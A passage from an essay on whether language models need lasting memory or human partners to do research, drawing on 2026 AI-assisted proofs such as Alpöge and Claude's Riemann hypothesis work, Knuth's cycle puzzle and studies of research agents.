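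*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by people and AI systems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release earlier that month. At least 12 of the 17 had gone unsolved in all of Epoch AI's attempts with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer model may have had more computing per problem, and it didn't have to finish every proof in Lean. Even so, a better-trained model appears to have added more solutions within two months than Epoch AI got by spending another $200,000 on the older one.

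## Human researchers as the memory of a joint project

Epoch AI's agents had no mathematician to consult while they worked on the Erdős conjectures. In much research with language models, however, a person stays with the project throughout. She gives the model the problem and the background she thinks it needs, then reads what it writes. If the session doesn't solve the problem, she may start another a week later, giving the model a useful lemma from the first and leaving out the approach that failed. The model's weights are the same in both sessions, but she passes on what she has learned through her choice of what to put in its context.

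The researcher may be choosing the problem, remembering what failed, judging which ideas are promising, and checking the result. Some of these jobs are easier to replace than others. Suppose a problem has 30 possible approaches, only one of which works, and each session can test one. A model that picks at random and keeps no record needs 30 sessions on average. If somebody crosses off the failures, the average falls to 15.5. If somebody with good judgment also narrows the list to three at the start, it falls to two. Remembering failures therefore saves at most about half the work here, and a text file could keep that record. Good judgment saves far more, as long as the right approach is among the three.

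### From rough forces to smooth ones

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on fluid equations with language models for most of a year before OpenAI's September run. They collaborated privately, without formal involvement by their employers. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and started from a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been developing for several years.

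The main Navier–Stokes equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. With ν = 0, this becomes the Euler equation. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa studied blow-up with a force. That may sound too easy, because one can choose a motion u that reaches infinite speed and then calculate the f that would produce it. The catch is that this f usually becomes infinite too.

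A much simpler equation, du/dt = u² + f, has the same difficulty. The function u = 2/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1, but it needs a force f = −2/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite. The function u = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1 too, but needs no force. For a real fluid, mathematicians have to design a motion whose infinite parts cancel closely enough that the remaining force stays finite.

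Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved this with rough forces, which can be differentiated only a limited number of times. The Millennium problem requires a smooth force, with no such limit. Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to close this gap. They progressed slowly for most of the year, working through the literature and strengthening preliminary results. They first obtained blow-up with a smooth force for a fluid moving through a porous material, such as water through sand. On 15 August 2026 they obtained it for the Boussinesq equations, which include buoyancy, and for the Euler equations. Buckmaster called the first model-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". They verified it in Lean on 22 August and then worked around the clock to understand it.

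People chose this problem and the general approach. Buckmaster says that the programme did not originate with him, Alpöge or a language model, and he thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for it. Buckmaster and Alpöge also carried the project from session to session, partly in their own memory and partly through their drafts, all of which they put into Codex. Without them, the models would probably have had no reason to spend a year on this route.

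It is less clear that the year of accumulated understanding produced the August results. Language models also improved during that year, so the same people might have succeeded in August even if they had started in July. Buckmaster thinks the important lesson is that a mathematician and a model can now do all this work in a month.

### Whether a model would have found the forced route

OpenAI's agents also used a smooth force in their Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that it had given its model only the problem statement. He found this hard to believe because he knew of almost nobody else working on the forced route. He thinks a model wouldn't arrive at that route in a few days from the problem statement alone. He says he learned during the same call that a whole team had worked on the problem and had started with the unforced version. Buckmaster says he doesn't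 know whether OpenAI used his data, and he accuses nobody of doing so.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that they accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It also says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's.

A weakness of Buckmaster's argument is that statements C and D of the official problem allow a force, so anyone who reads them learns that the route is permitted. Nothing in them suggests that it is promising, but the agents' stored copy of the internet probably included papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which could have suggested this. Even so, people helped choose the route there too, since OpenAI's researchers suggested those statements to some of the groups.

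The run casts doubt on whether the choice required a specialist. With that suggestion, the agents went further in four days than Buckmaster and Alpöge had in a year, though the agents had far more computing power. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that data from the pair's sessions helped to improve its models, but if it did, the agents may have gained some of the specialists' knowledge through the models' weights.

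### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the day he and Buckmaster posted their unforced Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told CNN Türk that solving the Riemann hypothesis was his dream. As a student he had secretly planned to work on it decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might then be useful.

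The proof took about six weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, dates the start to OpenAI's release of 6 October. Alpöge recognised an argument in that release as a version of Stepanov's method without multiplicity.

Stepanov's method proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis that is about counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. The mathematician constructs a polynomial of degree D, not zero everywhere, that has a root at each of the N solutions. Each root must also have a multiplicity of at least M, as 2 is a root of (x − 2)³ with multiplicity 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counted with multiplicity, so

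N × M ≤ D, which gives N ≤ D/M

If the polynomial has degree 1,000, there are at most 1,000 solutions, or at most 100 if each is a root of multiplicity 10. A root's multiplicity is found by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number such as 12, which makes the method hard to transfer to the primes.

Alpöge says he chose the approach. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the project to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He and Claude then considered using theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, in place of multiplicity.

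On 20 October he settled on a sum over powers of primes. In its simplest form, each power of a prime p up to X contributes ln p. For X = 10, the powers are 2, 4, 8, 3, 9, 5 and 7, and the sum is

3 ln 2 + 2 ln 3 + ln 5 + ln 7 ≈ 7.8

For large X the sum is close to X, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that the difference is not much larger than √X. Claude suggested applying √X theta lifts one after another, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge mentions this as one of tens of contributions that amazed him. The breakthrough came on 15 November and the generalised result the next day, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

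Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the proof's central ideas as a conflict between divisibility and size. A whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ is either zero or at least 1,024 in size. The proof constructs far more complicated objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large, and this eventually limits the error in counting primes.

### What Alpöge contributed and what he doesn't understand

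Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The later part of the argument uses highly symmetric functions called automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, which he says he has little mastery of. He describes Claude's part by paraphrasing a summary Claude wrote, and he warns that his description might make no sense. The timeline also came from Claude, after what he calls a thorough search. Alpöge brought a plan from his student days, but he relied on Claude to reconstruct the past six weeks.

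When Alpöge announced the proof, apparently no person understood all of it, and much of it existed only as text. This is evidence against premise 2, because the project had accumulated more than he had absorbed. It is weaker evidence that Claude could have done the work alone. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, thought that Alpöge had played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

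In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari is more cautious. He says that Alpöge has perhaps been better than any other individual at getting new theorems out of AI. Calegari suspects this is due to both skill and access to better models and more computing, but he doesn't know how much each contributed. Alpöge didn't say in his announcement which version of Claude he used, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out. He also thanked many colleagues without explaining what they had done.

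The closest comparison is Anthropic's August run, in which Claude had no mathematician to direct it and got only a partial result. The difference suggests that an expert's direction helped a lot. But Claude may have improved between August and November, and OpenAI had published the argument that Alpöge started from.

On 6 October, Alpöge recognised a piece of a plan for the Riemann hypothesis among 722 manuscripts on many subjects. Without him, the project would probably have missed this connection. A model with the whole release in its files might have made it, but somebody would have had to ask the model to look and then judge whether the connection was worth six weeks of work.

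### What people and programs have checked

Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, without an ordinary paper. His note said a written version had passed 250,000 pages, but he later said this was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Several people have checked the Lean code.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports the checks he ran at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, and the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions its users normally accept. A second, independently written checker went through the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems and found no errors.

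These checks would mean little if the file stated the wrong theorem. On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library, certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the proof used the library's own definition of the hypothesis.

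Alpöge admitted on X that his code "is full of garbage", according to Hindustan Times. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000, both of which prove the same five theorems. The next day, Rubinstein reported that the compact version had passed every check, including one with six different kernels, the small programs that do the final check on each proof. Sernau's team had shortened the code by more than 99% within five days, so most of it was not needed for the argument.

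People's understanding of the proof is much less advanced. Rubinstein's guide, which he is writing with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 intermediate statements but doesn't yet fully prove any of them. Root.cz mentions two other accounts, written largely by AI, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. It also reports that nobody had completed an independent human review. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not consider awarding its prize until at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the proof.

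Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Conrad had a stake in the matter, since he had spent months reading a rival proof by his former student Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years, and *Hurried Announcement* (ravivakil, 2026) describes the work as "all human, with no AI". According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, the 940-page draft remains unconfirmed because readers using AI soon found possible problems and the main theorems about the zeros still needed to be stated and proved.

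### Claude's notes on Knuth's cycles

In *Claude's Cycles* (2026), the computer scientist Donald Knuth describes a smaller project whose memory was kept mostly in a text file. He had spent several weeks on a puzzle about m³ points, each labelled with three numbers i, j and k between 0 and m − 1. Each point has three outgoing arrows, one for each number, leading to the point where that number is 1 higher, or 0 if it was m − 1. The task is to divide all the arrows into three closed tours that each visit every point exactly once.

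Knuth had a solution for m = 3 and wanted a general one. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to update a file of notes after every program it ran, before doing anything else. After 31 explorations, which took about an hour, Claude found a rule that works for every odd m above 1. For the first tour, let s be the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. Then:

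- if s = 0, raise i when j = m − 1, and otherwise raise k;
- if s = m − 1, raise k when i = 0, and otherwise raise j;
- for any other s, raise k when i = m − 1, and otherwise raise j.

With m = 3, the tour that starts at 000 goes on to 001, 011, 012 and 010, and returns to 000 after visiting all 27 points. Stappers tested the full solution for odd values of m up to 101, and Knuth proved that it always works.

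Knuth chose the problem, and Claude mostly decided which ideas to pursue. During the search, Stappers mainly made Claude keep its notes. He had to remind it repeatedly, and some search results were lost when errors forced him to restart it. Without him, Claude would probably have lost more of its earlier work, but a simple program could have blocked each new exploration until the notes were up to date.

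### A shared workspace for failed attempts

The AI co-mathematician that Google presented in May 2026 saves failed attempts in a workspace that its agents share with the mathematician, so she doesn't have to remember every dead end or explain it again in each session. She still brings the problem and can judge which results are worth pursuing. If she left, the project would still have its list of failures but might lose her reasons for caring about one lemma more than another.

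A bare list of failed approaches can also mislead, since it would have included the one that Wiles later revived. To help in such a case, the workspace would have to record what each approach lacked, so that somebody could return to it once the missing piece was found.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In laboratory research, a model's contribution is harder to separate from what people already knew. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

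If the group is right, people chose the system long before Claude worked on it, and they supplied at least some of the evidence. They would also have known which experiments had failed, which published papers often leave out. Lean can't check a claim about an enzyme, so researchers have to test it with experiments.

How much the group mattered to the discovery depends on what its members told Claude. If their messages already contained the main finding, Claude may have done little more than restate or extend it. If the messages contained only measurements, and Claude was the first to see what they meant, it made a real contribution to a discovery that still depended on four years of other people's work. Complete, dated records of the sessions would help decide between these accounts.

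## Solving posed problems and forming new concepts

After the proofs of 2026, defenders of the argument may make the narrower claim that models can solve problems people have posed but can't form new concepts or theories. Their explanation is that forming these takes understanding built up over years, which a frozen model lacks. That explanation could be wrong even if models have formed no new concepts.

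Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, a position paper that also promotes their own research system, define a posed task as

Q = (P, R, G, T, V)

Here P is the problem, R is its representation (the variables and ideas used to express it), G is the goal, T is the set of tools, and V is the method of judging answers. Solving a posed problem means finding an answer while all five stay fixed, whereas forming a new concept means changing R.

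A proof that needs a new definition is hard to classify, because it solves a posed problem by forming a new concept. One example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from an 8 by 8 grid. Trying out arrangements doesn't change how the problem is represented. The easiest solution adds colour to the representation, though the problem doesn't mention it. If the squares are coloured alternately black and white, opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement works.

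Évariste Galois did this on a far larger scale. Mathematicians had already asked which polynomial equations can be solved using only arithmetic and roots. Galois answered by studying the ways to rearrange an equation's solutions, and his work helped found group theory, which physicists and chemists now use too. He died at 20, after only a few years of research. So work on a posed problem can lead to a major concept without taking decades.

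A good test of a new concept is whether people can use it on problems it was not made for. A new definition is not enough by itself, since a long formal proof contains many that serve a single step. The test takes time to apply. In a March 2026 interview with Patel (*Terence Tao*), the mathematician Terence Tao said that nobody can grade an idea's fruitfulness in isolation, because it depends on what others later do with it.

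### What Wolf and Tao expected

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a version of the claim in *The Einstein AI model* in early 2025. He wrote that he had been a straight-A student but turned out to be a mediocre researcher, unable to invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thought language models had the same weakness. They filled gaps between what people already knew, he argued, whereas Copernicus had proposed something that contradicted nearly everything he had learned.

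Wolf expected that AI would fairly soon produce a more elegant proof than the best mathematicians' proofs, but said this would not count as a breakthrough on Einstein's level. He compared it to move 37, a famous surprise move by Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which he considered an excellent answer to a question already set by the rules of Go. He thought an Einstein-level breakthrough would be more like inventing Go, a comparison he repeated to Fortune (2025) that June. In mathematics, he thought the equivalent would be connecting unrelated fields in a way that opens a new area of research.

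The 2026 proofs therefore don't refute Wolf. But he blamed training and tests that reward correct answers to known questions, rather than a lack of lasting memory, and wanted developers to encourage models to doubt what they had learned. His own story also casts some doubt on the idea that lasting change is what models lack. His brain changed with his work every day, and by his own account he still had no original ideas.

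Tao came closer to linking new concepts with accumulated progress. He told Patel that the Riemann hypothesis was prized partly because mathematicians were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created", or a new connection found between separate areas. In a typical top-journal paper, he said, existing methods handle about 80% of the problem and the author invents something for the rest. He had not seen AI tools do that last part. He compared them to machines that can jump over a wall or fail, but can't hold on halfway up and jump again from there. He added that a new session keeps no memory of what the previous one did.

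Eight months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the hypothesis. But Tao's remark allowed for either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between old areas, and the second is a weaker achievement. The remark was also only an expectation, since nobody knew what a proof would look like.

### Old methods in new places

Many of the 2026 proofs seem to combine methods that mathematicians already had. Thomas Bloom read the full output behind May's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. He thought the model combined "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques, as Marcus reports in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. Most people who had worked on the conjecture believed, as Erdős did, that it was true, so they had spent little effort looking for a counterexample. Marcus also published comments by the computer scientist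 Cal Newport, who compared the model to the software that lets architects design more daring buildings.

That result partly meets Wolf's demand for a system that asks whether everyone is wrong. But a conjecture is either true or false, so considering the unpopular answer requires no new concept. For the same reason, the 78 counterexamples that Leech and colleagues count among the 372 October results are not by themselves evidence of new concepts.

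One of the August results concerned games for two players who share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. If they can't always win one game, their chance of winning n separate games at once should fall as n grows. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at least polynomially (like 1/n), and OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially (like 0.9ⁿ). In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques "probably known, in some collective fashion," to specialists in other fields. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier, and it had made little progress.

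Roman Sauer was more impressed by a similar case. One of his favourite tricks is to replace a manifold, a smooth space such as the surface of a sphere, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two October problems that, he wrote, could not be farther apart. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions "deeply creative". The concept was Sauer's, but the model found two new uses for it. If creativity means finding connections, this is good evidence of it. Wolf would still ask whether the connections open up a new area.

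Experts disagree less about the quasi-Riemann proof than their excitement suggests. Frank Calegari, as Leech and colleagues quote him, praised the theorem rather than the originality of the method, calling the theorem a very strong intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof used many things "people had toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Leech and colleagues cite a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality, with a question mark. They note that the manuscript proves a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after removing certain others, and that it describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

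OpenAI also released a weaker version, which excludes zeros with a real part above 11/12. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, it drew on techniques that Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed. Dunn said on 22 October that it was too early to tell whether the work would help with the full hypothesis.

By then Alpöge was already building on another argument from the October release. He describes one of the two ideas he started from as "already new and shocking", and it seems to be the argument he had recognised in the release. If so, a model produced an idea that an expert found surprising and then used on a harder problem. This is the best evidence so far that a model has formed a concept that passes the test of reuse, though a person had to see what the idea was good for.

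### A long-sought proof in three pages

The October release also included a proof about L-functions, which generalise the zeta function. Number theorists had long feared that some of these functions might have a Landau–Siegel zero, which is a zero at a real number very close to 1. Such a zero would badly disturb the expected pattern of the primes. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that he and others had spent decades trying to rule them out.

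Within a month, mathematicians had posted a series of simpler proofs. Ben Green of Oxford produced one by talking the problem through with Astra. Tao called it "particularly elegant", and Green said he claimed no human originality. Several people then simplified Green's version further with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened it to three pages. He said the proof became shorter because he had been trying to use more elementary classical tools.

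So the problem did not require a new theory that would take hundreds of pages to develop. The experts who failed to solve it knew far more than a three-page classical proof requires, and some of what they knew may have led them in the wrong direction. But a short proof can contain a new concept. The colouring argument for dominoes takes three sentences, yet a person who never thinks of colouring the grid could study it for years without finding the argument.

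Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another of the new proofs, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. This kind of work turns a correct proof into something people can use elsewhere, so some of the concepts may become clear only after others rewrite the proofs.

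### The proof that nobody has absorbed

Nobody can yet say which of Tao's two outcomes the Riemann proof represents. Keating's first impression was that it used "completely different" ideas from the October result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (November 2026) described the proof as too long, broad and rough for anyone to judge whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. The proof's use of theta lifts in place of the multiplicity in Stepanov's method looks like a new connection between two known subjects. Whether that connection also starts a new type of mathematics depends on what else people can do with it.

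In March, Patel asked Tao how anyone would notice a great new concept inside a machine-checked proof. Descartes's coordinates joined algebra to geometry, but in Lean they might look like an ordinary function on the real numbers. Tao replied that people could study each lemma separately, set aside the familiar ones, and see which of the others the proof needs. He expected some mathematicians to specialise in cutting down giant proofs this way. Anthropic's staff have already removed most of the Riemann code, but a reader still can't tell from a shorter program which idea mattered.

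If that work produces a new concept, Alpöge and Claude would share the credit. It might show that a person, a frozen model and a large body of saved text can form a concept together, but not that a model can form one without any accumulation, since the project went on for weeks.

### Who poses the problems

Some mathematicians think the more important work comes before the proof. Nicholas Williams wrote in *Proofs and Prompts* that mathematicians also have to "think about what the good conjectures should be in the first place". Henry Wilton described open problems as a resource the mathematical community built up over decades or centuries. The October model drew heavily on that resource. Each well-chosen conjecture already reflected someone's judgment about which objects mattered and which questions about them were worth asking.

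But the release can't show that a model is unable to pose such questions. OpenAI told its model to solve existing problems, so there was little chance that it would propose a new research programme. To test whether a model can pose such questions, researchers have to leave part of the representation unspecified.

### Finding the structure of simulated systems

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, did this in November with 80 simulated systems. The name comes from "ansatz", physicists' word for the assumed form of a solution. In one system, an agent can measure two populations and change the supply of a nutrient. It might suppose that the populations harm each other directly:

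dx₁/dt = ax₁ − bx₁x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of the populations. In the true system, each population instead lives on a hidden food store, which the other population uses up. In simplified form, the equations for the first population and its store z₁ are

dx₁/dt = ax₁z₁ and dz₁/dt = u − bx₂z₁

where u is the nutrient supply. Estimating a and b is routine once the form is right. The agent has to find the form, including the fact that the stores exist.

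The agent has a budget for experiments, such as holding one population constant or giving it a sudden boost. It writes a model of the system as a short program, and a fitting program estimates the coefficients. The final model must then predict experiments the agent never saw, including interventions, starting conditions outside the normal range, and much longer runs. For most systems, the average error on even the hardest group of tests must be less than a tenth of the system's normal variation.

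GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Seven other models solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 systems without randomness, Astra solved 39, while nine conventional methods together solved 14.

The nine models failed 490 times. In 268 of these cases, the agent had already bought enough data. The true equations passed the tests when Ji and colleagues fitted them to that data with the coefficients unknown. In another 180 cases, the true equations passed only if the fitting started from the true coefficients, and in the other 42 the data were insufficient. A second comparison also suggests that the failing agents' equations had the wrong form. On systems that Astra had solved, its equations passed in 193 of 210 attempts when the researchers fitted them to a failing agent's data, while the failing agents' equations passed in 11 of 197 when fitted to Astra's data.

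Agents often failed even when they knew which variables existed. Four of them repeated 18 systems with all the hidden variables shown and still failed in 55 of 72 attempts. In a network of twelve parts, Astra and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash both found all sixteen connections, but only Astra found equations that predicted well. Agents also trusted a close fit too much. DeepSeek revised its model of the two populations and reduced the error on its own data by 76%, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126.

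These tasks resemble forming concepts more than proving a stated theorem does, because R is partly open. Ji and colleagues still supply the modelling language, with its stock of possible terms, and decide what counts as a good prediction. An agent can discover that a hidden food store exists, but it can't invent a kind of mathematics that the language doesn't contain.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether a discovery about one system helps an agent solve a related one. A fresh copy of the agent investigated a second system that shared a mechanism with the first, sometimes starting with a program from the first. Agents with a correct program solved the second system in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for those without one. When the researchers replaced the shared mechanism with another, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64. A written result therefore helped when the systems shared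 a mechanism, but the researchers didn't test whether training the agent on the first investigation would have helped more.

### Research questions that agents could not answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents even more open-ended problems, the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables have changed in character. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model, and money for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

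The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with little human help. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tested a few signals inside a model and, when they failed, concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents started with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Across fifteen rounds of review, a separate copy of the model never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the design. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the failures recurred.

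Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions. Stronger models have also come out since. The comparison with people is uneven too, because the original authors had spent months on their questions. That time may have improved their judgment about which results to trust, but it also gave them longer to run experiments.

It is also unclear whether more memory would have helped, since the agents could keep a research log and finished with more than half of their model budget unused. Some members of the team attributed the failures to poor judgment or a lack of creativity. Others attributed them to agents becoming locked into an early belief, a problem that forgetting more might reduce.

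Neither study isolates the effect of lasting memory. Ji and colleagues' transfer test could do so with one more group, in which a copy of the model trains on the first investigation before it starts the second. If that copy did better than a frozen copy with the same computing budget and the full record in its context, the change in the weights would explain the difference. To resemble years of research, the test would need a series much longer than two systems, with later systems depending on concepts from earlier ones.
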